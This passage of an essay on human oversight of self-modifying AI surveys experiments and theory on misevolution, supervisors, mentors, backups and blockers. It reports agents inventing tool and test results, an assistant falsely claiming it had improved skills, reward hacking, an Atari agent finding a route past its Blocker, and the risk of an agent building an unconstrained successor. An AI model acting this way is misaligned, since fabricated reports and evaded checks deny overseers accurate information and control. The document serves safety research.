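The researchers proposed scanning new tools for faults and checking them again before reuse, but didn't test this. They did test agents on outside tools that contained hidden harmful code, and at first no model refused more than 7.28% of them. An instruction to check for safety raised refusals to only about 69% in two of the more capable models.

Most of these experiments measure whether a system refuses harmful requests, but the third premise is broader. A system could become less willing to refuse and still be able to notice a bug in its own code. In a small experiment that comes closer to the premise, Shao and colleagues gave agents tasks that needed a certain tool, but made sure the tool didn't work. GPT-4.1 invented a result in 60% of cases without a memory of earlier plans and in 70% with one, and a Qwen model's rate also rose by ten percentage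 points. There were only 30 cases, so each increase amounts to three more invented results. The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes invented test results too, and a system that does this is in a poor position to judge its own changes.

### Accidents waiting to happen in personal assistants

People also use self-modifying systems outside the laboratory. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined two popular open-source assistants, Hermes and OpenClaw. Most of the tests involved deliberate attacks, but several of the weaknesses they found could cause problems without an attacker.

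Hermes regularly reviews its conversations and writes new "skills", small programs for later use, with no limit on how many it may create. In one test, a user asked for a skill that would review all the other skills and save improved versions. Hermes wrote a program that copied each skill's file, put the heading "Improved" at the top, and reported how many skills it had refined, though it hadn't improved any of them. The program did add files, and each new skill could trigger another review, which could create more skills.

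Lin and colleagues warned that this process could fill the disk and slow the assistant until it stopped responding. They counted the attack as successful if Hermes saved the harmful skill, which it did in all three runs. This shows that the safeguards were missing, but not how quickly an ordinary user's assistant would become unusable.

Hermes's memory could cause a slower failure. It saves raw conversations and never discards old ones, so later prompts may contain more and more irrelevant text. This leaves less room for the current task, and eventually the prompt may exceed the length the model can accept. If a user mentions a password, Hermes may save it and bring it into a later conversation. In another test, a user spoke in confidence about stress and trouble sleeping, and the assistant created a lasting skill that looked for signs of the user's emotional state.

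OpenClaw is more cautious. It saves a lesson only if the reward signal is strong enough, removes private details, and waits for the user's approval before it adds a new ability. But it also has no way to forget old memories, and neither assistant keeps earlier versions of its learned skills for a user to restore.

### When ability and safety both improve

Self-improvement doesn't always make a system less safe. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two self-training systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, on six starting models, with and without an automated supervisor. The supervisor was a separate language model that reviewed the proposed tasks, reasoning, answers and results. It pointed out problems without giving solutions, and a summary of its comments went into the instructions for later steps.

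The clearest success was an R-Zero run that started from a model with eight billion weights. Another version of the loop had fixed safety rules in its instructions but no supervisor.

| Measure | Starting model | Loop alone | Loop with fixed rules | Loop with supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding score | 61.2 | 65.5 | 65.3 | 64.6 |
| Maths score | 39.2 | 44.7 | 44.8 | 44.9 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded (lower is better) | 19.2% | 12.8% | 11.2% | 7.9% |
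| Harmfulness score from 1 to 5 (lower is better) | 1.84 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.57 |
| Resistance to reward hacking | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |

With the supervisor, the model ended up better than it started on all five measures. None of the other five supervised runs did, though most improved on three or four.

The loop alone made the model better at coding, maths and resisting harmful requests, but much more prone to reward hacking. Someone who tested only for harmful responses would have concluded that the loop was safe. The result also shows that self-training doesn't always reduce refusals. R-Zero may have had less safety behaviour to lose because it started from a base model, which hadn't had the usual safety training, but the Absolute Zero models that started from base models still got worse.

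There are two reasons to be careful about the supervisor's success. The percentages for reward hacking all fit a test with only 41 questions, in which case the gain from 34.1% to 73.2% is a rise from 14 correct responses to 30, which is still large. The supervisor may also have passed on some hints about what the test would measure. Its rules warned against "unnecessary freebies" and mentioned refunding a user, and the test came from Shao and colleagues, whose examples include agents that give needless refunds. The training tasks were about coding, though, so the model didn't practise refund cases.

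The run was also short, at 60 steps. It doesn't show that the model would have stayed safe for hundreds more.

### Does supervision prevent the harm?

Comparing a system before and after it modifies itself can show that harm occurred, but not that human oversight would have prevented it. Most of the experiments above, including nearly all the work on misevolution, make this kind of comparison. The tests of remedies come closer to testing oversight, but most add an instruction or a round of training after the harm has been done. None of them lets a person refuse changes as the system makes them.

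ANCHOR does compare supervised and unsupervised loops, and the supervised ones generally did better. In all six pairs, the supervised model produced fewer harmful responses than the unsupervised one. It was also more resistant to reward hacking in five pairs and equally resistant in the other. In the R-Zero run above, supervision modestly increased the average time per step, from 17.4 to 19.3 minutes. Reviewing only 30% to 40% of the material gave nearly the full benefit in the two models on which Shi and colleagues tested this.

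But the supervisor was another AI, and it could give feedback but not veto changes to the weights. Every supervisor in the study was also larger than the model it supervised, whereas people overseeing a highly capable system may be less capable than it is. So the experiment supports the idea that outside criticism helps, but it gives little evidence about whether people could provide that criticism equally well or whether a veto would add anything.

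Yu and colleagues tested the effect of examples that people had labelled beforehand. Nobody watched the training or decided whether to keep its results, and the main comparison was of reasoning ability.

The comparison between the two assistants is the closest thing to a test of human approval. Lin and colleagues tried 40 harmful changes on each. Hermes saved all 40 through its automatic review, while OpenClaw queued all 40 for the user's approval, which the researchers counted as blocking them. This shows that an approval step can stop a change from taking effect automatically, but not that users would reject the harmful ones. Someone who receives dozens of plausible requests a day might approve most of them without reading closely. The assistants also differed in many other ways, and the changes were attacks, not accidents.

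No published study seems to have compared the harm done by the same self-modifying system with and without a person who could refuse its changes. The survey of multimodal agents also treats it as an open question whether a system can stay safe through repeated changes if no human influences its goals, feedback, updates or actions.

A direct test would start many copies of one system from the same point. Some would change themselves freely, some would need each change to pass an automatic safety check, and some would also need a person's approval. For changes to weights, that person would have to judge by test results. The researchers would then measure ability and safety on tests that played no part in the decisions, and count how many good changes the overseers had refused. Comparing the last two groups would be especially useful, because if they did equally well, the system wouldn't need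 a person to approve each change.

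## Mistakes that cannot be undone, and learning from a mentor

The argument's fourth premise is that some mistakes are permanent, so a system can't learn to avoid them by trial and error. Kosoy (2019) illustrated the problem in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* with two simple worlds. In one, an agent receives a reward of 1 every time it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a state where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does. The other world is the same with a and b swapped.

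The agent has to choose its first action before it has seen any evidence of which world it is in. Each action ruins it in one of the two worlds, and choosing by coin toss gives it an even chance of ruin in either. A faster computer or a better learning rule wouldn't help, because the agent has nothing to learn from yet. If a mentor who never enters the bad state takes the first action while the agent watches, the agent learns which world it is in and doesn't need the mentor again.

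The state that gives a reward of 0 forever is a trap. Kosoy defined traps in terms of regret, which is how much less reward the agent obtained than the best policy would have. Researchers usually say that an agent has learned its environment if its regret grows more slowly than time, so that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. For example, an agent whose regret after T steps is √T has a regret of only 1,000 after a million steps. In a trap, regret grows by a fixed amount at every step, and nothing the agent does later can make up for it.

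Most theoretical guarantees for learning agents rely on assumptions that avoid the problem of mistakes that cannot be undone. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others assume that time is divided into episodes, and that the agent either returns to its starting point after each episode or is judged only on how well it does from wherever it has ended up. Kosoy observed that algorithms designed under such assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter if they work for a broad enough range of environments. This is acceptable in a video game, but not in surgery or in flying an expensive spacecraft, if no simulation is accurate enough to practise in.

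### Why thorough exploration is fatal

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) showed that even asymptotic optimality, a much less demanding goal than low regret, leads to disaster. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from wherever it is by then. In symbols, V* − V^π → 0, where V^π is the discounted future reward the agent can expect under its policy π, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V* is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. This must hold with probability 1 in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

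This standard is lenient. An agent that blunders into a trap in its first minute can still meet it, because it can do no better once trapped.

According to the theorem, an asymptotically optimal agent in a sufficiently difficult environment will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. This follows from a more general result that any event will either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable kind of situation in which a fixed course of action would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. An agent is incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible. This counts as incapacity rather than safety because almost anything with real abilities can find a way to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues gave the example of a psychiatric hospital, where even a pen can give a patient the means.

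"Sufficiently difficult" refers to their No Heaven assumption, which is that no sequence of actions in the true environment brings the agent's value close to the maximum of 1. If there were such a heaven, an agent that had found it could safely stop exploring.

The proof shows that the agent has to try everything.

1. Suppose that in some recurring situation, the agent takes a certain course of action 99 times and then never again.
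2. Imagine another environment that is identical to the real one until the hundredth try, and gives perfect rewards forever after it. A program could simulate this environment too, so the agent must also be asymptotically optimal there.
3. Since the agent never makes the hundredth try, it would see the same things and behave the same way in both environments. In the imagined one, it would keep passing up perfect rewards, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. This is a contradiction.
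4. The agent must therefore take every course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. Some of these courses could destroy it. If each such try has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

The agent can't skip the hundredth try just because it is very unlikely to lead to heaven, since the standard allows no exceptions for unlikely environments. One of the researchers recalled wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it improbable and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

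The theorem depends heavily on requiring the agent to be optimal in every computable environment. Few engineers would require this, and the result doesn't apply to an engineer who can rule out most environments beforehand. The theorem also gives no timescale, so destruction might take longer than the life of the universe. But it shows that no method of exploring can both guarantee eventually finding the best policy in every such environment and keep the agent safe from permanent harm.

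### The cost of giving up exploration

The theorem does not apply to an agent that stops exploring. A Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to possible environments and maximises expected reward, may stop on its own. AIXI, the idealised agent that leaves itself out of its own world model, is a Bayesian agent.

In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the first step has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets no reward, it then assigns a probability of only 1 in 103 to the higher reward ever starting. Another try would have an expected value of at most about 0.46, so the agent chooses the safe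 action from then on.

This is sensible by the agent's own standards, but if the higher rewards do start, the agent will get half of what it could forever and never find out. Stopping exploration doesn't make an agent safe either. Whether a Bayesian agent avoids traps or enters them depends on the probabilities it starts with, and a newly built system may start with bad ones.

### How much help an agent needs

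An agent can learn about dangerous actions from a mentor without trying them. But if it has to ask about every action, the mentor is effectively doing the job. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) identifies conditions under which an agent can ask less and less often.

In their model, the agent sees an input at each step and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the agent's chance of getting through all T steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through minus its own. Plaut and colleagues assumed that advice carries over between similar inputs: if two inputs are a distance d apart, applying the mentor's answer for one to the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, where L is a constant.

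Even with this assumption, they proved that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor shrinks to zero as T grows, the agent's worst-case expected regret approaches 1. This means the agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid.

To see why, suppose that the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the agent can't infer which one from neighboring sections. If L is 1, a wrong action has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe. Over a million steps, an agent that asks for help 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000.

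This is a worst case because the mentor's policy is as irregular as a list of coin tosses. The same paper gives an algorithm for cases where the agent is given a learnable family of policies that includes the mentor's. In one version, if the family has finite VC dimension and the inputs aren't too concentrated, both the regret and the rate of asking go to zero as T grows. Whether supervision can taper off therefore depends partly on whether the overseer's judgement follows a pattern that the system can learn. Nobody has shown that expert judgements about which edits to an AI are safe follow such a pattern.

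### Three rules for asking

The positive results differ mainly in how the agent decides when to ask the mentor. They all assume a suitable mentor exists, so they can show what a mentor makes possible, but not whether people are good enough to be one.

In response to their theorem, Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, an agent that asks a mentor to take over when it expects to learn a lot. Mentee starts by assigning probabilities to every computable environment and to a range of policies the mentor might be following. It then estimates how much its beliefs would change if the mentor took over for one step, two steps and so on. The larger the expected change, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it maximises its expected reward.

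The mentor needn't be close to optimal, but people must trust it not to explore recklessly. Cohen and colleagues proved that Mentee's chance of asking the mentor goes to zero and that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The chance of asking falls because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty. If it kept expecting to learn some fixed amount from the mentor, it would eventually have learned more than there was to know.

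They also tested a simplified version on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave rewards, and others were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. The test favoured Mentee, because few real mentors know where every trap is.

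The guarantee also covers only Mentee's exploration, which is safe because the mentor does it. When Mentee acts on its own to collect reward, it may generalise badly from what it has seen and enter a trap.

Kosoy's delegative learning closes this gap, but needs stronger assumptions. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the mentor behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a stretch of time. Before each action, the agent checks whether every hypothesis it still considers plausible allows that the mentor might take that action in the same state. If any hypothesis rules this out, the agent lets the mentor act instead.

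Kosoy requires a mentor who never enters a trap and who has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action in every state. The agent takes only actions that such a mentor might take, so it avoids traps unless it has wrongly discarded the true hypothesis, which is unlikely. It can also perform far better than the mentor, who may choose the best action only occasionally.

The guarantee depends on the agent's planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the horizon becomes 16 times longer, the bound on the average shortfall per step halves, and the bound on the number of requests for help only about doubles. But with 100 times as many hypotheses, both bounds are more than 1,000 times larger.

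Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, dropped the finite list of hypotheses and allowed infinitely many states. Their agent asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. It works out which action it would take, finds the most similar earlier case in which the mentor chose that action, and asks for help if that case is too different from the present one. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions of the mentor.

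Advice again has to carry over between similar states, and the mentor's policy must come from a known, learnable family. The mentor can be suboptimal, because regret compares the agent's performance with the mentor's from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches a good state and the agent falls into a trap, the agent's regret includes everything it loses afterwards. Plaut and colleagues proved that both this regret and the number of requests grow more slowly than T. They believed this was the first such guarantee for infinitely many states that neither uses resets nor assumes that every error is recoverable.

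The growth may be only slightly slower, though, because both bounds are roughly proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. If we ignore the constants, the limit on the share of steps spent asking is:

| Dimensions | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

These are upper limits, so a real agent might ask much less often. Plaut and colleagues suggested that a set of the mentor's earlier decisions could reduce the need to ask. They also acknowledged that their agent needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar states, which nobody has.

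### Golden Handcuffs

Another approach is to make the agent avoid novelty. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers enough of its most probable models of the world to cover, say, 95% of its belief, then chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it randomly samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor. It asks if the mentor's expected reward under those models is clearly higher than its own worst-case estimate, or if that estimate is zero. With high probability, such an agent will never be the first to cause an unprecedented event, provided the event isn't too complex, and its designers don't have to list the events they fear.

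*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves a similar effect more simply. All true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes that trying something new could gain it little and might lose it a great deal.

At every step where a mentor isn't already in control, the agent does the following.

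1. It estimates the value of its best policy. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor takes the next action.
2. Otherwise, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, it hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. If neither applies, it takes the action that it expects to bring the most reward.

The check on value works as a safety trigger. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. So with L = 999, a 0.2% chance of this outcome is enough to bring in a mentor.

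Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but a vanishing share of steps. They also proved that if L is large enough, the agent will never cause a simple event on its own initiative before a mentor has caused one like it. An event is simple if a short program could recognise it. So if the mentors never cause a particular catastrophe, and a short enough program could recognise it, the agent will never cause it either.

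The required L doubles with every extra bit in the program. For a catastrophe that takes 100 bits to describe, which is very short for a program, L would have to be about 10^30 multiplied by an unknown constant. A large L also makes the agent overly cautious. The proven limit on the number of steps on which the safety trigger brings in a mentor is proportional to L. With L = 999, a discount factor of 0.99 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about seven million steps. The real number could be much lower, but for L = 10^30 the limit is too high to be useful.

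Even without the safety trigger, the agent may depend on its mentors for a very long time. Suppose γ is 0.99. At step t, let η be the chance that the agent hands over control, and let H be the number of steps in a mentor's turn. The agent acts alone for an average of (1 − η)/η steps between mentors' turns, so the mentors' share of the steps is H/(H + (1 − η)/η).

| Around step | Chance of handing over | Length of a mentor's turn | Mentors' share of steps |
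| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% |

A proof that reliance on a mentor eventually vanishes doesn't show that it vanishes soon enough to matter. At one step per second, the agent would reach the millionth step in 12 days, the billionth in 32 years and the trillionth in about 32,000 years. A faster agent would get there sooner, but a human mentor would have to keep up with it. Ebtekar and Cohen chose this schedule to make a proof work, and another schedule might require less help. They also allow the mentors to be trusted AI systems, which could act as fast as the agent.

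The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. Ebtekar and Cohen pointed out that it will be prevented from reaching an outcome that requires more ability than any mentor has. This is awkward for self-improvement, where people want the system to do things nobody has done before.

### Treating an edit as an action

These theorems are about an agent that acts on an environment. Its beliefs, its way of learning and its rule for asking for help stay fixed, whatever it does. The theorems apply to self-modification only if an edit counts as an action and the parts it changes count as part of the environment. Kosoy's example then becomes a choice between two edits, one of which permanently ruins the system. The system can't tell which one, but a mentor who knows can choose the safe edit.

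The guarantees hold only if the system keeps its rule for asking the mentor every time it edits itself. Mentee asks less over time because it has less to learn, but a system that deleted the rule would stop asking without having learned anything. The rule would have to be in code that the system can't change, like the part of Eurisko that Lenat protected. Even this might not be enough, since Ebtekar and Cohen warned that their agent might create a successor without the same constraints. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be powerless to stop the successor.

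It is also unclear who could be the mentor. Kosoy argued that for any task people can do, someone already knows enough to avoid the traps, and the difficulty is getting that knowledge to the machine. This is reasonable for surgery, but there may be nobody with relevant experience of editing a newly built AI. A mentor who refused every edit would prevent unsafe ones, but a guarantee of matching that mentor would only ensure that the AI does as well as a system that never changes. Such a mentor would also fail Kosoy's condition in any state where the best action is to make an edit.

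Another difficulty is judging which code edits are similar. Plaut and colleagues gave the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which probably carry much the same risk of cancer. But two code edits that differ by a single character can have completely different effects. A better description of the edits might put those with similar effects close together, but producing it would require knowing what the edits do.

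The mentor's role also differs from an overseer's. In these designs, the agent follows its own rule for when to let the mentor act, and the mentor cannot block an action that the agent takes without asking. So the theorems more directly support giving a new system access to help than giving people a veto.

Asking a mentor for help might sometimes work better than letting the mentor block actions. Cohen and colleagues noted that a mentor may never take some dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger if somebody else proposes it. An engineer who makes only edits she understands may therefore be a safe mentor, even if she would be a poor judge of the strange edits an AI might suggest. If a mentor can recognise dangerous actions as they arise, Cohen and colleagues preferred to let the mentor block them, since this interferes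 less with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

### Can backups make every edit reversible?

People can roll back software after an edit that ruins it and then try something else, which they can't do with a patient or a spacecraft. In Kosoy's example, an agent with a backup could try one edit, see the result, and start again if it had chosen badly. Self-modification would then resemble learning in episodes, where trial and error works and traps don't matter. If this objection is right, the fourth premise is false for self-modification, and much of the case for a mentor fails.

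The objection seems largely right for edits that a system tries out in isolation. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested each new version before relying on it, so a broken version wasted little more than the time spent on the test. Cohen and colleagues made a similar point about children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm but not a neck, and the child can then explore fairly freely. An isolated computer with good backups protects a program in much the same way.

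But a backup restores only the system. If an assistant rewrites the way it handles email and the new version sends a patient's records to the wrong address, restoring the old version doesn't bring the records back. If the faulty version has copied itself to other machines, restoring the old version doesn't stop those copies. Isolating the system prevents such harm, but most systems have to leave isolation to do useful work. The permanent mistake may then be letting the edited system act, rather than the edit itself.

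A backup is also useful only if somebody discovers the damage and still has a version from before it. If an engineer keeps the last 30 nightly copies and a fault goes unnoticed for 45 nights, every copy contains the fault. Keeping all the copies would avoid this. If the fault persists once it appears, the engineer can find the bad edit among 1,000 versions in about ten tests, by testing the middle version and then repeating the search in whichever half must contain the change.

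This search requires a test that reveals the fault and a reason to run it. Absolute Zero's coding and maths scores, for example, did not show that its models had become less safe. Going back also discards the useful changes made since the fault appeared, unless the engineer can separate them from the bad one. The longer the fault goes unnoticed, the more of these changes there are to lose, so developers may be tempted to patch the current version instead.

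Someone or something must also decide when to restore a backup. If the system decides, damage to its judgement may stop it from recognising that it needs to. A rule that restored the previous version whenever the score fell would have kept version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine, even though its perfect score did not reflect a real improvement.

A separate program that the system can't edit can make the decision instead. For example, the program could restore the last good version whenever the system stops responding or fails a fixed set of tests. This wouldn't require a person, and would probably be faster and more consistent than one. But it would catch only the damage that its tests measure. A person's judgement is most likely to help before a system takes actions that a backup can't reverse, or when the available tests would miss the damage.

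## What feedback people can give, and whether a system stays open to it

The argument's fifth premise is that an overseer can supply what a new system lacks without too great a burden. How much an overseer can supply depends on the form of the help. A rating, an example and a refusal carry different information, and only some of them arrive before harm occurs. The amount also depends on whether the system keeps accepting help once it can change itself.

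### Five ways to respond to a change

Suppose a coding assistant is about to replace the tool it uses to edit files. The engineer responsible for it could respond in five ways.

| What the engineer does | What the assistant can learn | What it costs her | Earlier failure it could catch | Earlier failure it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rates the result afterwards (reward) | How good the result looked | Little time | The AI Scientist's runaway copies, once they had started | Traps, and false gains that look good |
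| Does the job herself as an example (demonstration) | One good way to do it | The time and skill to do the work | Traps she knows how to avoid | Mistakes in work that nobody knows how to do |
| Steps in and puts a mistake right (correction) | Where it went wrong and what to do there | Constant attention | Eurisko's bad rules, which Lenat deleted most mornings | Slow damage with no obvious moment of error |
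| Lets nothing happen until she agrees (approval beforehand) | Whether this change is acceptable | A decision on every change, and delay | Shortcuts that an agent openly describes | Absolute Zero's loss of safety, which came from harmless-looking training data |
| Lets changes happen unless she refuses (veto) | That this change is unacceptable | Less time, if she trusts most changes | The same as approval, if she looks in time | Anything she doesn't look at |

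A demonstration usually gives the most information. If there are 1,000 possible edits and only one is right, an engineer can show the assistant the right one in a single demonstration. If she only says yes or no to its proposals, the assistant will need about 500 attempts on average to find it. Turing saw this problem in teaching by reward and punishment alone. But a demonstration also takes the most skill. People can often recognise bad work that they couldn't have done well themselves, so an overseer may still be able to judge the assistant's work when she can no longer demonstrate how to do it better.

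Robotics researchers have tried to combine demonstrations with interventions. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) supplements demonstrations with a supervisor who watches the agent and overrides actions that could lead to catastrophe. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several related methods. In DAgger, an expert shows what to do in situations the learner has reached, which the expert's own demonstrations rarely include. RLIF penalizes the learner when a person takes over, so it can learn from people who notice trouble but don't know the best way out of it.

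Approval and veto differ in what happens when nobody responds to a proposed change. Suppose the assistant proposes 100 changes in a day and the engineer has time to review 20. If each change needs approval first, at most 20 take effect. If changes take effect unless the engineer vetoes them, at least 80 take effect unreviewed.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. This may have happened when a customer-service agent tested by Shao and colleagues received a high rating for an unreasonable refund. From the rating alone, the agent couldn't tell that the customer was pleased for a reason its makers would dislike.

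### Raising an AI by education

Some researchers have proposed making teaching the main way to control self-improvement. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) objected that researchers usually start with a system and a candidate change, then ask whether the system can prove that the change is safe. This leaves out how the system thought of the change and how it became able to judge it. Schmidhuber had designed the Gödel machine, so he was partly criticising his own approach. The three researchers also doubted that proof would make such a system safe, because they didn't think human designers were wise enough to write a flawless utility function.

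Steunebrink and colleagues proposed "experience-based AI", which would build its abilities from experience while its makers controlled its growth through education. Teachers would need a "test theory", a way to measure how well the system understood its lessons. The system would also have built-in drives that it couldn't delete. The researchers acknowledged that it might still bypass a drive, for example by altering its own hardware, and that careful programming couldn't prevent this. The tests would therefore also have to show whether the system understood its constraints and had come to value them.

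The proposal is therefore only as good as its tests, and a test of values is much harder to write than a test of arithmetic. The researchers' proof of concept was an earlier system, AERA, which had learned to take part in a dialogue by observing people. AERA supports the claim that such a system can learn from experience, but not the claim that education would keep its values intact through many rounds of self-modification.

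In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink (2017) also wanted discussions of responsibility to distinguish the people who build an AI from those who teach it. If education shapes a system as much as he expected, a well-designed system could still turn out badly because it was taught carelessly.

An earlier proposal, *AGI Preschool* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2009), put more emphasis on measuring progress. It described virtual worlds, loosely modelled on preschools, for teaching and testing early versions of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Goertzel thought an AI that had reached human level would be fairly easy to recognise, but one that was partway there would be much harder to judge. A preschool offers tasks that a beginner can make progress on, though it provides feedback without oversight.

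Researchers at Cambridge have applied a similar idea to agents that edit their own code. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that such agents stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can measure, so the researchers make the evaluation harder as the agent improves. The Cambridge Machine Learning Systems Lab's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) compares this to teaching a beginner, who doesn't get the final exam on the first day. It also acknowledges that if the evaluation can change in any way, a higher score no longer means that the agent has improved.

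### How far the comparison with a child goes

The comparison explains why a beginner might need easy tasks, close attention and protection from permanent harm, and why a teacher might supervise less as the beginner shows good judgement. It is less helpful for judging how much protection a program needs, because people can copy, pause and restore programs.

These differences mostly make supervision easier. Unlike a child's parent, a program's teacher can pause the learner between lessons, try the same lesson on ten copies, and restore any copy that learned something bad to its earlier state.

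But copying makes an undetected fault more serious. A flaw that a school overlooks in a pupil's judgement affects one adult, but if a company overlooks a flaw in a model and runs a million copies, every copy has it, and the same unusual situation could make them all fail at once.

The comparison with teaching a child is weakest when interpreting test results. Children resemble one another and their teachers, so a teacher who sees a child pass a test has a fair idea of how the child did it. A program may pass by a method that no child would think of. A self-modifying program might also undo the effects of earlier lessons by rewriting the parts of itself that it learns with, which a child can't do.

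### Trial without Error

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a person could stop a learning program from ever making a particular mistake, and what that would require. The experiment used three Atari video games and defined one event in each as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

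The method had three stages.

1. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty.
2. The researchers used these decisions to train a second program, the Blocker, to recognise catastrophic actions.
3. The Blocker took over from the person, and the agent played at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

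Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Saunders and colleagues also tested agents that received the penalties but could still carry out the catastrophic actions. Their catastrophes became much rarer but never stopped. In Pong, this was because the agents forgot what they had learned. Once an agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, it no longer received the penalty, and further learning gradually weakened the avoidance until it tried the area again. Even the agent overseen by the Blocker kept attempting catastrophes, about once in every 100 games, but the Blocker stopped it. This is good evidence that feedback can't always replace a veto, at least for a system that forgets as it keeps learning.

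The Blocker in Pong also worked on agents it hadn't been trained on, including one that had been trained to seek out the forbidden area. An early version for Road Runner was less reliable. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of the first level, where it could earn more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The Blocker had probably been trained on too few examples of this to recognise it, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

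The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training examples and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so a little more human attention helped a lot. But someone had to notice the failure first, and they couldn't have learned of it from the agent's score, because the agent earned its points by dying.

The human labour was affordable because the catastrophes were common and easy to recognise. Saunders and colleagues estimated the cost as:

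human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × number of catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, saw one catastrophe in every 166 observations, and needed about 120 catastrophes to train the Blocker, which comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. In a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames just to find all the places where it could fall to its death, and a person would need at least a year to watch them. The researchers concluded that their method wouldn't scale.

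An overseer's program therefore learns most from an hour of supervision when the agent is a beginner that makes many mistakes. This is a reason to watch new systems especially closely, but the rare mistakes of a more experienced system may still be harmful.

The experiment is also easier to supervise than self-modification, because the researchers chose catastrophes that a person could see coming and avert at the last moment without being good at the game. A harmful edit to an AI may look reasonable when the system makes it and do damage much later.

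The researchers suggested ways to save labour, including calling on the person only in unfamiliar situations. Nine years later, *UniIntervene++* still found that human-in-the-loop systems for robots generally leave the operator to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It gives these jobs to another AI and keeps the person ready to take over for safety.

### Reviewing work that people could not do themselves

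The Atari overseer could tell at a glance that an action was bad. AI research is harder to judge, and its overseers may have to review work they couldn't have done themselves. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) frames it as what to do once models become smarter than people.

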